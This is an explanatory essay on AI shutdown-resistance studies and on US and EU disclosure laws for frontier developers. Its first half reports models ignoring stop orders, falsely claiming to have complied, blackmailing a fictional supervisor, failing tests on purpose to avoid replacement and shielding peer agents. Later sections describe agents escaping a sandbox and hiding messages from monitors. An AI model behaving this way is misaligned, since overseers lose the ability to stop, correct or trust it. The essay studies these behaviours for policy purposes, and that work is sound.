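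One commenter thought the post had missed the point. They argued that a model that resists shutdown because it has worked out that shutdown would stop it from finishing its task is doing what the theory of instrumental goals predicts. If a firmer instruction makes it comply, that only shows that the model currently gives more weight to instructions. The reply was that this is evidence of a model protecting its current task, but not of a general tendency to preserve itself. Both points seem right. The disagreement is about what more capable models will do, which a test using maths problems can't settle.

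### Stop requests during ordinary work

*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) tested obedience in a wider range of work. The team, which included Thornley, made three criticisms of earlier tests: results from a few scenarios may not carry over to other work, published scenarios can end up in training data and be recognised by models, and a model has no way to distinguish an operator's plain-text stop request from an attacker's.

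ShutdownMod takes a recording of an agent at work, cuts it at a chosen point, inserts a stop request and logs what the model does next. The model can stop, postpone, refuse or have the surrounding software check the request's digital signature. The researchers used 50 recordings from each of three sources: SWE-bench Verified, a set of bugs in real software; Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks; and SWE-chat, a collection of real conversations between developers and coding agents. They tested seven models with six kinds of request at ten points in each recording, for a total of 63,000 tests.

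Overall, models failed to stop in 0.8% of tests on SWE-bench, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench and 1.4% on SWE-chat. The researchers also ran a smaller set of tests without the signature check. In another set, they hid an unauthorised stop request in a file or query result, which the models should have ignored. The Terminal-Bench results were as follows.

| Model | Failed to stop, signature check available | Failed to stop, no check | Stopped for a hidden request |
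|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Anthropic's Fable 5 ignored almost a quarter of the shutdown requests it couldn't verify and none of those it could, so it seems to have been cautious about who was asking. Gemini 3.1 Pro nearly always stopped for its operator, but it usually stopped for an intruder as well. Saboteurs could exploit a kill switch that anyone can trigger by leaving a sentence in a file. The signature check is an easy way to avoid having to choose between a model that ignores some legitimate requests and one that obeys intruders.

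Models sometimes failed to comply with a shutdown request even after the software had confirmed its signature as genuine. These cases made up about 61% of the failures on SWE-chat, but less than 1% of all SWE-chat tests. Some models wrote that the task came first or that they had nearly finished. Others treated the request as a reason to hurry. When a message said that the agent had used 95% of its budget and must terminate immediately, Kimi K3 wrote, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". A few failures may be slips, since in 18.5% of those on SWE-chat the model agreed to stop but chose the "postpone" option.

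Models often disobeyed without saying so. In 77% of the failures in tests without a signature check, the model neither stopped nor formally postponed or refused, so an operator who watched only for refusals would have missed most failures.

These rates are far below those from the maths quiz, but the two experiments aren't directly comparable. ShutdownMod used newer models and gave them a clear way to stop. It also gave them nothing to tamper with, because the researchers recorded the models' proposed commands without running them. Biyani and colleagues point out that an agent that manipulated its operator into never asking for a shutdown would get a perfect score.

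Some older models disobeyed much more often. In *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, Munirathinam (2026) gave GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini a routine server health check and told them to halt after the first or second command. They didn't stop in any of 40 runs. When the order was a message in the conversation, the agents mentioned it in every final report, but they still ran about two and a half more commands on average, which was most of the remaining work. When the order was in the output of one of their own commands, they didn't mention it in any report. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped 80% of the time in the same test. The agents that kept going simply finished the job and did not try to prevent a shutdown.

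### When the decision is about the agent

In another kind of test, the agent gets no order and has to make a decision that affects itself. In *SurvAIval* (November 2026), Zhang, Li and colleagues ran 15 models through 142 scenarios in which a simulated person raises a problem and leaves the decision to the agent. In one, a hospital pharmacy's agent finds that its own dose checks are faulty. It should file a safety report, but doing so will get it switched off.

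Agents showed what the researchers call self-preservation in 26.4% of 6,944 runs, with rates ranging from 4% for Gemini 4 Argon to 64% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The definition is broad enough to include an agent that protests and then complies, as well as one that cancels its own shutdown. But in 70% of the self-preservation cases, the person didn't get the outcome they needed.

Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 61%, close to Gemini 3.1 Pro, but in 43% of its cases it handed the decision back to the person. That counts as delay, though it is arguably what a careful assistant should do. Gemini 3.1 Pro concealed something in 55% of its cases and intervened directly in 46%. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol sometimes objected or delayed but never concealed anything or intervened directly. Of the nine kinds of decision, agents were most reluctant to give up access or computing power, which they resisted in 69%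 of runs. Resistance to shutdown ranked near the middle.

An agent's own account did not reliably show whether it had complied. In 35% of the cases, the agent promised to take the step but never did, and in another 9% it falsely reported having taken it. Operators should therefore check whether an agent has shut down instead of relying on its answer.

Some agents also protected other agents that they had instructions to shut down. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Yujin Potter and others, *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, that found this behavior. In SurvAIval, the agent sometimes had to shut down a helper or another copy of the same model. In 70% of the cases where it resisted, it intervened directly. These results are a good reason not to rely on one agent to shut down another.

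According to Futurism, OpenAI reported that its o1 model tried to deactivate an oversight mechanism 5% of the time when a test led it to believe it would be shut down for acting on its goal. Thorstad recalls that Anthropic's report on Claude 4 caused a stir in 2025 by describing how the model blackmailed a fictional supervisor who planned to shut it down. *The Law of Stop* reports that in a later Anthropic study, leading models from several companies did the same in 79% to 96% of runs.

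Those scenarios put the model under unusual pressure, so the rates are weak evidence of how it behaves in everyday use. Good results need the same caution. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that observing no failures in its alignment tests doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

### Four explanations

The behaviour could come from a survival drive, from training that rewards finishing tasks, from unclear instructions, or from the model recognising that it is being tested. Several experiments changed one of these factors while holding others fixed.

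Threatening Gemini 2.5 Pro with deletion did not make it resist shutdown more once its instructions were clear, as it should have if the model had a strong drive to survive. *Instrumental Choices* (2026) tested whether agents would break rules to get something useful and found that they rarely did. Making a shortcut more useful for the task had more effect than existential framing.

SurvAIval found a clearer effect. Resistance blocked the right outcome in 24% of runs when agents faced permanent deletion and 12% when they faced restrictions instead. In a separate comparison, agents deliberately failed a knowledge test 24% of the time when a high score would lead to their replacement and deletion, and 5% of the time when the score had no consequences. These results may differ from Google DeepMind's because its researchers gave a clear order, while SurvAIval left the decision to the agent. A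 threat to the agent seems to affect its behavior more when its instructions leave it a choice.

Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, looked for self-preservation in models' advice. They asked 23 models to judge each proposed upgrade twice, once in the role of the system in use and once in the role of its replacement. Most models opposed the upgrade in the first role and favoured it in the second in more than 40% of scenarios. The rate was 61% for GPT-5.2 but only 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The reversals were most common when the replacement was only slightly better. This is a good reason not to ask a model whether to retire it, but it isn't strong evidence of a survival drive, since a model that argued for whichever side it was given would produce the same result.

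There is stronger evidence that models resist shutdown in order to finish their task. Resistance disappeared when the shutdown came after the maths problems, and ShutdownMod's models often gave unfinished work as their reason. In *Just Do It!?*, Shayegani, Hines and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in tests without a shutdown. They gave nine models 90 computer tasks that were unsafe, unclear or impossible, and the models carried on anyway in about 81% of cases on average.

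SurvAIval also distinguishes the pull to finish a task from agents' concern about their own fate. When agents faced restrictions instead of deletion, the share of runs in which they cited their own fate fell from 10% to 3%, while the share in which they cited the task stayed at 12%. When the work was sure to get done without them, the share citing the task halved and the share citing their own fate didn't change. Agents also protected an ordinary piece of software from a cost cut at least as often as they protected themselves. None of these experiments varied how the models were trained, so although they show the pull, they don't show that too much reward for finishing tasks caused it.

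Unclear instructions explain most of the resistance in the maths quiz, but they don't explain every case. A model that confirmed a signed order to terminate and then kept working is unlikely to have misunderstood the order.

Recognising a test can make a model more or less likely to misbehave. In a third of the runs in which Gemini 2.5 Pro didn't comply with the original instructions, its reasoning included the possibility that the shutdown notice was part of the real puzzle. With an advance warning, there were fewer failures, but the share rose to 89%. Gemini may have treated tampering as the clever answer. Recognition had the opposite effect on Claude Opus 4, according to Zhang and colleagues. It blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs in which it described the situation as real and in 6.5% of those in which it described it as a test.

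In SurvAIval, telling agents that they were in an evaluation lowered the rate only from 68% to 60%. Kimi K3's private reasoning described the scenario as a test in 95% of runs, yet the model still showed self-preservation in 29% of those. Recognizing the test is therefore probably not the main cause of the behavior in that study, but it makes any exact rate hard to apply to ordinary use.

### Outside the tests

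*The Law of Stop* notes that nobody knows how often AI systems resist shutdown in real-world use. Its closest evidence comes from a benchmark of realistic, harmless tasks, in which resisting shutdown was one of the least common kinds of misbehaviour, at about 16%.

It also analyses 1,213 reported incidents of harm involving AI and finds that nobody stopped the system in roughly 80% of them. Where a stop had been possible, people usually lacked the authority or the technical means to carry it out. With agents, they mostly lacked the technical means. These figures don't measure how often agents ignored an order to stop, because in most of the incidents there may have been no such order.

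*Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) rebuilt reported incidents and found that most of those that caused real-world harm involved no attacker. In these cases, the agent did its task but missed an ordinary hazard. *The Law of Stop* describes an agent that obeyed too readily. A stranger changed his display name to match the owner's and told the agent to shut down. The agent complied, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges.

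In the break-in at Hugging Face, AI agents got round barriers meant to contain them. *The Law of Stop* argues that this showed AI resistance outside the laboratory, but the incident is much better evidence of agents escaping a sandbox to pass a test than of agents resisting shutdown.

A faulty stop button can also make a model look disobedient. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) describes a test in which somebody interrupted an agent during a 30-second command. The software immediately reported that it had aborted the command, but the command ran to the end in all three trials. An observer might have blamed the model, which played no part in the failure. Better training of the model wouldn't fix this, so the button itself needs testing.

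A model that ignores a stop request usually can't keep itself running, because its operator can still shut down the harness, the software that carries out the model's instructions. Munirathinam tested a harness that checked for the halt signal and ended the run itself. This method stopped all 120 runs across six models, while leaving the decision to the models worked only 23% of the time on the same task.

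An agent can interfere with its own shutdown if it has access to the mechanism for stopping it. The models in the maths quiz could tamper with the shutdown script because it was on the computer they were using. If the researchers had ended the run from a machine the models couldn't access, Grok 4 would have stopped, whatever its instructions said about finishing the maths.

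## What would disclosure rules make AI developers reveal?

How a company sets up an AI agent determines whether the agent can reach the mechanism that would stop it, and outsiders usually can't see that setup. A disclosure rule could require the company to reveal it, but most existing rules mainly cover other things.

Disclosure proposals cover four kinds of information. The first is how a developer built a model, including the training data, computing power and methods. The second is what the developer's tests found, especially any dangerous abilities. The third is where the model runs, how the company uses it internally, what its agents are allowed to do and who monitors them. The fourth is any incident in which something went wrong.

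In the insurer's case, the night manager would mostly need to know about the agent's operation, meaning which accounts it can use and who can cut it off. The developer couldn't disclose all of that, because the insurer chose some of the settings.

The rules also differ in who sees the information. Anyone, including competitors and criminals, can read a published document. A regulator can receive more sensitive material in confidence. An auditor working inside the company can look through records that the company might not have thought or wanted to send to anyone.

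### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains that lawmakers who act early may lock in rules that don't work, but waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 therefore lets companies design their own safety practices but makes them disclose the evidence, so that officials can check it and write better laws later. The approach comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which an expert group wrote at Governor Newsom's request.

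The law applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, roughly what 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips could do in five months of continuous training. Most of the duties fall on "large" developers, those that also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

A large developer must publish a safety framework explaining how it decides that a model has become dangerous, what it does then, how it protects unreleased model weights, and how it manages the risks of using its own models internally. If it makes an important change to the framework, it must publish the new version and the reasons for the change within 30 days. When it releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved.

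Some information goes only to the state. Large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from internal use, normally every three months. Any frontier developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent threat, according to the California Assembly's analysis. The law exempts both kinds of report from public-records requests, according to the California Legislature's summary of the bill. From 2027 the office will publish an anonymised annual summary of the incidents.

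SB 53 therefore makes developers reveal a good deal about how they test their models, something about how they operate them, and almost nothing about how they build them. A separate California law, AB 2013, requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data.

A large developer can be fined up to $1 million for each violation, including breaking its own framework. A company at the revenue threshold would take in that much revenue in about 18 hours. Only the state's attorney general can seek the fine.

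When developers must follow a published framework, outsiders can check whether they do. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's framework called for. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards didn't apply to that model. The accusation was not an enforcement action, but the group would have had much less basis for it without a published framework. The dispute also shows a weakness in the law, because companies that can be fined for breaking their commitments have a reason to keep them vague.

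### Would OpenAI have had to report the July break-in?

SB 53 sounds as though it should cover what happened at Hugging Face, but its definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. The law lists four kinds:

- Somebody gets at, alters or steals a model's weights without permission, and this causes death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
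- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The break-in caused no known death or injury, which rules out the first and third. For the second, The New Republic's *Risk Assessment* puts the law's threshold for catastrophe at serious injury to more than 50 people or $1 billion in damage, and the break-in fell far short of both.

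Deception is the remaining possible ground for disclosure. ExploitGym, the test OpenAI's agents were taking, measured hacking skill rather than deception, so the exception for tests might not apply. The agents had got round controls on internet access and left each other messages in places OpenAI wasn't watching. But OpenAI could reasonably argue that using an unwatched folder didn't deceive anybody, or that the break-in didn't show a higher risk of catastrophe.

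*ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), from the Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, says it is unclear whether any incident of the past year, including this one, met the reporting threshold. It adds that much of what people know about recent losses of control comes from companies' voluntary reports. OpenAI's long technical account of July is an example, since the law may not have required any of it.

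OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but seems to have thought it too weak after the break-in. In August, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company wanted the state to toughen the law.

### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, became law in December 2025 and takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version legislators first passed set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on the understanding that the legislature would amend it to be closer to California's law, which it did in 2026. The maximum fines are now $1 million and $3 million.

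New York will require developers to report a safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee the developers. The department already supervises banks and insurers, so it should have experience reviewing companies' descriptions of their own risks.

Illinois followed in mid-2026 with SB 315, which also requires large developers to undergo an independent audit. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that advocates had wanted an audit requirement in the other two states, but neither state's final law included one. The Assembly's analysis shows that California legislators dropped a requirement due to start in 2030 to address opponents' concerns.

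MultiState finds the three laws nearly identical in their definitions, requirements and enforcement. One safety framework could therefore satisfy all three, which would make compliance much cheaper than meeting three different sets of requirements. The similarity also means that a gap in one law's definitions may appear in the others.

### What the European Union asks for

The EU's AI Act requires much more disclosure about how models are built. Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had to keep technical documentation on a model's design, its training methods and data, and the computing power and energy used. They must give this to the EU's AI Office or national regulators on request. They must also publish a summary of the training data and give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its abilities and limits. Developers of free open-source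 models are exempt from much of the documentation requirement unless a model poses "systemic risk".

The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model reaching that level, or of learning that it will. The developer must then evaluate the model, including by attacking it as a hostile user would, and must reduce the risks, secure the model and report serious incidents "without undue delay".

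A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, fills in the details. A company that signs it sends the AI Office a safety framework and, before releasing a model, a report on the model's risks and the tests used to assess them. The code also replaces "without undue delay" with specific deadlines for a first report: two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the code. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Companies that don't sign must still obey the Act and show in some other way that they do.

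The Commission has been able to fine model developers since August 2026. The maximum is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, that is €600 million, compared with $1 million in California.

European regulators can therefore learn far more than Californian ones about how a company made its model, though the public sees little of this beyond the data summary. The EU is probably weaker on models that never go on sale, because its duties mostly apply to models that a company puts on the European market. They may not cover an internal research model like the one most active in July. California at least requires regular summaries of the risks from internal use.

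### What the AI Kill Switch Act would keep secret

The House bill is mainly about shutdown, but it would also require a covered company to report a covered incident to the Secretary of Homeland Security within 15 days of learning of it. The bill doesn't specify what the report must contain, so officials would presumably decide that when they wrote the detailed rules. They could also subpoena documents and witnesses.

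The public couldn't get any of this through a records request, because the bill exempts nonpublic information that companies submit from the federal Freedom of Information Act and from state, local and tribal equivalents. Congress would hear of an incident only after the Secretary had ordered a company to act. The bill also doesn't require the Secretary to warn an incident's victims. If a company discovered that its agent had broken into a hospital and reported this on time, the hospital might still hear nothing from the company or the Secretary.

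This kind of secrecy isn't unusual, since California's incident reports are exempt from public disclosure too. A company will probably write more frankly about an unrepaired flaw if hackers can't read the report. But California also requires published frameworks and an annual summary, while the House bill wouldn't require companies to publish anything.

The bill's general fine would also apply to late reports, so a company that was 30 days late could owe $60 million. The Secretary would have to consider whether the company had voluntarily disclosed the violation. The 30-day allowance for technical defects also covers trivial violations, and a company's lawyers would probably argue that a report a week late was trivial.

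The table sorts the three regimes by what they reveal and to whom.

| | California's SB 53 | EU AI Act and code | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction | Almost nothing | Data summary to the public, details to regulators | Nothing |
| Testing | Summaries to the public | Detailed reports to regulators | Nothing |
| Operation | Framework to the public, internal-use risks to the state | Risk management to regulators | Nothing routine |
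| Incidents | To the state | To regulators | To Homeland Security |

### How much difference the deadlines make

In the OpenAI case, reporting deadlines could have run from 5 July, when responders found that somebody had taken control of Artifactory, or from 20 July, when the company connected its agents with the break-in. The next table assumes that the event was reportable under each rule, which is doubtful for most of them, and that each rule was in force.

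| Rule | Deadline | Report due if the clock started on 5 July | Report due if it started on 20 July |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's AB 1 (proposed) | 24 hours | 6 July | 21 July |
| New York's RAISE Act | 72 hours | 8 July | 23 July |
| EU code, serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | 10 July | 25 July |
| California's SB 53 | 15 days | 20 July | 4 August |
| AI Kill Switch Act | 15 days | 20 July | 4 August |

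The agents ran commands on Hugging Face's servers from 11 to 13 July. A report within five days of the first event would have reached officials before the break-in began, and one within 15 days would have reached them a week after it ended. If the deadline ran from the later starting date, even an immediate report would have come too late to prevent the break-in.

So the definition of an incident matters at least as much as the reporting deadline. A rule that applies only after injuries or a billion dollars in damage will usually not cover the near miss that comes first. But staff at a large developer probably see odd behaviour from agents every day. If they had to report every near miss, the regulator would have to pick out the one that mattered, which OpenAI's own staff failed to do in May and June.

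### Verifiers inside the companies

A company's report contains only what the company knows and chooses to write down. In September 2026, California began considering a way to address this limitation. According to the Governor's office, one proposal was to embed independent third parties in frontier AI companies to verify their safety frameworks and make their own assessment of the safety evaluations.

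In his executive order of 18 September, Newsom had asked experts to consider this and several related changes. MyNewsLA's *Newsom Expands AI Oversight, Advances ‘Kill Switch’* (2026) lists regular on-site audits, independent checks on the transparency reports and risk assessments companies file, and a wider definition of critical safety incidents that would include loss of control.

Two laws that Newsom had signed the week before provide part of the system for outside checks. SB 813 establishes certification for independent verification organisations, and AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors with standards for their independence. The California Assembly's analysis of an earlier version of SB 813 describes two levels of standards, one to test whether a system met the law's minimum requirements and the other to test whether it substantially exceeded them.

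The 18 November recommendations turned the September proposal into a call for mandatory, continuing outside oversight. The Governor of California's announcement says that independent testing should cover training and development as well as release, and that the state should set the baseline standards. This would address the problem of vague promises, because companies could no longer choose the rules they are judged by. Companies would also have to disclose how much they use AI to do AI research.

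On 7 December Bauer-Kahan introduced a bill, AB 1, to put much of this into law. It would require developers that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development to accept state-assigned evaluators. Developers would have to assess a frontier model for catastrophic risk before using it internally, as well as before selling it. They would have to report incidents within 24 hours, or within one hour if lives were at imminent risk. The bill widens the definition of an incident to include last summer's losses of control. In an emergency, the state could order a company to disclose information about an incident.

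The AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, strongly endorses AB 1, provided some technical faults are fixed, and thinks it brings SB 53 closer to what it should have been. He notes that AB 1 lowers the threshold to 10²⁵ operations, matching the EU's, and that some OpenAI employees have supported it in a personal capacity.

Other industries already use embedded evaluators. The US nuclear regulator, for example, stations its own inspectors at power plants. An evaluator would be useful for decisions like OpenAI's on 27 June, when staff looked into an alarm and let the test continue. SB 53 would not have required anyone to tell the state about that decision, but an evaluator with access to the alarm logs could have asked about it the same week.

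The evaluator would still have needed to realise that the alarm was serious, which OpenAI's own staff didn't, even though they knew the system far better. Singer and colleagues say that California needs to strengthen its whole system for evaluating AI, which suggests that good evaluators may be scarce. A state-assigned evaluator who relied on the company's engineers to explain every log would not be independent in practice.

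### Could Washington override the states?

In December 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state law by itself, but KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026) warns that some may face challenges under the order or the White House's national policy framework.

Congress could override the states. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) describes a bipartisan discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, that would block for three years state laws specifically regulating AI model development. Nobody has formally introduced it. As drafted, it could conflict with some of California's proposals on testing and controlling AI development, and probably with parts of SB 53.

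The draft would require an independent third party to assess developers, which SB 53 doesn't, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center at George Washington University. A company might therefore escape California's rules but still face an outside assessment. The Center also expects many frontier developers to follow the strictest common standard wherever they operate, so the three states could shape practice across the country even without a federal law.

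CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports signs of a consensus that developers should write and publish safety frameworks, despite the federal government's opposition to state rules. This is the easiest kind of disclosure for companies, since the largest ones had published such documents before any law required them. There is much less agreement about outside auditors.

### How much developers reveal now

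The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores AI companies out of 100 for how much they disclose about their main models. In the December 2025 edition, Wan, Klyman and colleagues gave 13 companies an average of about 40, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Companies disclosed least about their training data, their computing power, how people used their models after release, and what effects the models had.

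Some of the fall may come from a harder test, because the researchers changed the questions and added companies that had never taken part. The scores also measure openness rather than safety, so a company could score well by fully describing a poor safety programme. The 2025 edition came out before SB 53 took effect, so it can't show whether the law has helped.

Developers probably disclose even less about agents. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) covers public information about 30 widely used agents. The makers of 25 published no results from their own safety testing, and 23 had no public information about testing by outsiders. Of the 13 agents that could work with a high degree of autonomy, only four had any published safety evaluation of how they behave as agents.

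The index also records whether agents have a documented way to be stopped. Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot's Breeze, IBM's watsonx and n8n's agents had none, although they could act on their own. IBM's appearance here is odd given its top score in the other index. For some business platforms, the only documented options were to stop every agent or withdraw the whole deployment. An undocumented stop button may still exist, but it would be of little help to an operator who had to find it in an emergency.

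The new laws do little about this because SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU's model duties apply mainly to companies that train models, and a different company often turns the model into an agent. If the insurer bought an agent from a small software firm that hadn't trained a frontier model, none of these state laws would require the firm to publish how to stop the agent.

### What developers object to

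The best-funded objection to disclosure rules is that they would expose trade secrets. A competitor that knew which data and methods had produced a model could skip months of expensive experiments. At the end of 2025, xAI sued to block California's training-data law, arguing that even a summary of its training data would reveal valuable secrets and that the state was compelling it to speak.

This is a fairly good argument against publishing details of how systems are built, but a weaker one against reporting incidents, since knowing that a rival's agent broke into a server has little commercial value. SB 53 also lets companies black out trade secrets in what they publish, provided they describe what they removed, give a reason and keep the full version for five years. But the company initially decides what counts as a secret, and outsiders can't easily tell whether it has removed a trade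 secret or something embarrassing.

Publishing can also create a security risk. A detailed account of how a company monitors its agents would help criminals avoid the monitors. The agents could read it too, as OpenAI's agents read the public description of their test. SB 53 also allows companies to remove material for security reasons. Sending the details only to a regulator reduces the risk but doesn't remove it, because a government office holding every developer's weak points would be a very attractive target.

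The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* reports that critics fear the requirements could burden developers and hold back innovation. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* objects that large developers must file quarterly risk summaries even when nothing has changed. It argues that the filings could become "bureaucratic sludge" that hides the real risks unless officials analyse them properly.

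If ten companies qualified as large developers, the state would receive only 40 summaries a year, which one competent analyst could read. The cost would also be manageable for a company with $500 million in revenue. Reason's concern about empty filings is harder to answer, because a company could describe its risks so generally that it could submit the same summary every quarter. The obvious remedy is to let someone compare the summaries with the company's own records, but many developers would object to that more than to the filings themselves.

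Some people who are wary of regulation still prefer disclosure to the alternatives. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey's report for the American Enterprise Institute, calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow. In the findings of *California SB 53* (2025), the California Legislature acknowledged that smaller companies' models, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose a catastrophic risk and need further legislation. The worm and the self-copying described earlier both used small open models, which SB 53 almost certainly doesn't cover.

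## Can disclosure take the place of a shutdown mechanism?

A disclosure rule can't stop an AI system that is already running. People who prefer disclosure to a kill switch hope instead to prevent the emergency, and their case rests on three premises:

1. No single switch can stop a system that has copies, parts or effects on many owners' machines.
2. The harm such a system does follows from choices people made earlier, such as how to train it, what to let it use and whether to act on an alarm.
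3. A disclosure rule exposes those choices in time for somebody to change them.

They conclude that lawmakers should require disclosure instead of a kill switch. Wintermeier makes the points about distributed technology and human decisions in his criticism of the kill switch metaphor. The conclusion also depends on the claim about timing, because exposing a bad decision after it has caused damage is no substitute for stopping the damage.

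### Many owners

No single switch can shut down a distributed system, but several switches with different owners may be enough. In July, OpenAI and Hugging Face together ended the break-in, though it took many separate steps. The most capable models also still run mostly in data centres with known owners.

Having many owners makes disclosure harder too. If there are too many to send shutdown orders to, there are probably too many to collect reports from. The Australian man whose AI assistant took a stranger off a gym's waiting list would never have thought of filing a report, and a fraudster wouldn't want to. For an open-weight model, disclosure is most useful before the developer publishes the weights, while somebody can still decide against publishing them.

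A switch also has an advantage over disclosure when people ignore the law. A cloud provider can cut off a fraudster without his consent, while a disclosure rule mostly relies on the person who knows the facts to reveal them. The provider could report the fraudster instead, but its billing records show how much computing he bought, not what he did with it.

### Choices and side effects

OpenAI's account of the July incident lends a good deal of support to the claim about human choices. The company turned off safeguards for the test, gave many agents the same login to its software service and restarted the tests on 7 July. It also set 198 tasks that its models had never solved. According to OpenAI, 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their improvised message board were among these.

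Hugging Face's investigation also suggests that the agent was pursuing its task rather than trying to do damage. Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee, said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Forlini (2026) reports in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that whenever the agent sent a destructive command to a cloud service, it asked the service to simulate the command instead of running it.

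But some of the most important causes were unintended. OpenAI believes that the agents' habit of leaving each other messages was a side effect of training models to work in teams. It also found that a training run that contributed to the main model had reinforced complicated forms of cheating, which became more common during the run.

Each of these still resulted from a human choice, but that choice would have looked harmless on paper. A plan to train models for teamwork would have alarmed few readers in April, since OpenAI sells systems that do the same thing. To see a problem, readers would have had to predict the side effect. A record of what the models did in training would have been more useful than a statement of what the company intended.

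OpenAI couldn't have disclosed the trend in cheating at the time because it didn't know about it. Its researchers found the trend after the break-in, when they went back through the records with monitoring tools they had improved using what they knew by then.

### Was there time to act on a warning?

OpenAI did make one prompt disclosure before the break-in. On 6 July it told JFrog, which makes Artifactory, about the flaw that agents had used to gain administrator control. Responders had discovered the problem only a day earlier, and JFrog was the right company to tell. OpenAI had also blocked the vulnerable routes on its own copy of Artifactory. Two days later the agents got onto the internet through a different flaw.

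A warning to Hugging Face might have done more. On 13 May, an agent in a training run used a Hugging Face user's credential that was already exposed on the internet, and on 26 May other agents found six such credentials. If Hugging Face had known, it could have cancelled them and searched for others. The July break-in started with 14 credentials that an agent found in a public dataset.

This is the incident's best example of how disclosure might have prevented harm without a kill switch, and it would have taken one phone call. But OpenAI has no evidence that the May activity was connected to the July attack, and its staff may not have known about the credentials until much later. SB 53, California's disclosure law, probably wouldn't have required the call, because nobody had been hurt.

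The claim about timing is true in some cases. For disclosure to help, a company has to notice the problem, understand it well enough to describe it, and tell somebody who can act on it. Some of OpenAI's staff had seen warning signs in May and June, but the leaders handling the July response didn't know what the message board meant. A legal duty to tell outsiders might have forced the company to sort this out internally first, which would have been useful even if no outsider had read the report.

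Even if all three premises were true, the conclusion wouldn't follow. A landlord who tells the tenants about old wiring still needs a fuse box. The argument also needs the premise that disclosure would prevent so much harm that a switch to limit the rest wouldn't be worth its cost and risks. That might be true of a chatbot that recommends films, but it is very hard to believe of an agent with administrator access to a hospital's computer systems.

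### What disclosure gives the people holding the switch

Disclosure looks much more useful as a help to whoever has to order a shutdown than as a replacement for a shutdown mechanism. Feldgoise and colleagues list four questions that person may need to answer, and a company could answer parts of them in advance.

| Question | What a company could file beforehand | What somebody must find out on the day |
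|---|---|---|
| Where is the incident coming from? | Which agents it runs, and on whose machines | Whose agents are responsible |
| What is the least disruptive way to halt it? | What each mechanism stops, and who else would lose service | Which mechanism fits this incident |
| Who owns that mechanism? | Names and telephone numbers, for day and night | Whether anyone answers |
| How will anyone check that it worked? | An agreed test | The result |

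Filing helps most by showing who is responsible for each part of the system. If the insurer's agent were deleting backups at three in the morning, the night manager could look up whom to call at the developer and the data-centre company, instead of starting with a general enquiries line. The contact list would need regular updating, and the insurer would have to file its own part, since it chose the agent's passwords.

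Filing disclosures helps least in identifying the source of an attack. Hugging Face's team dealt with the July intruder on its own servers without knowing that it came from OpenAI, so they would not have known which company to call, even with a complete directory of emergency contacts.

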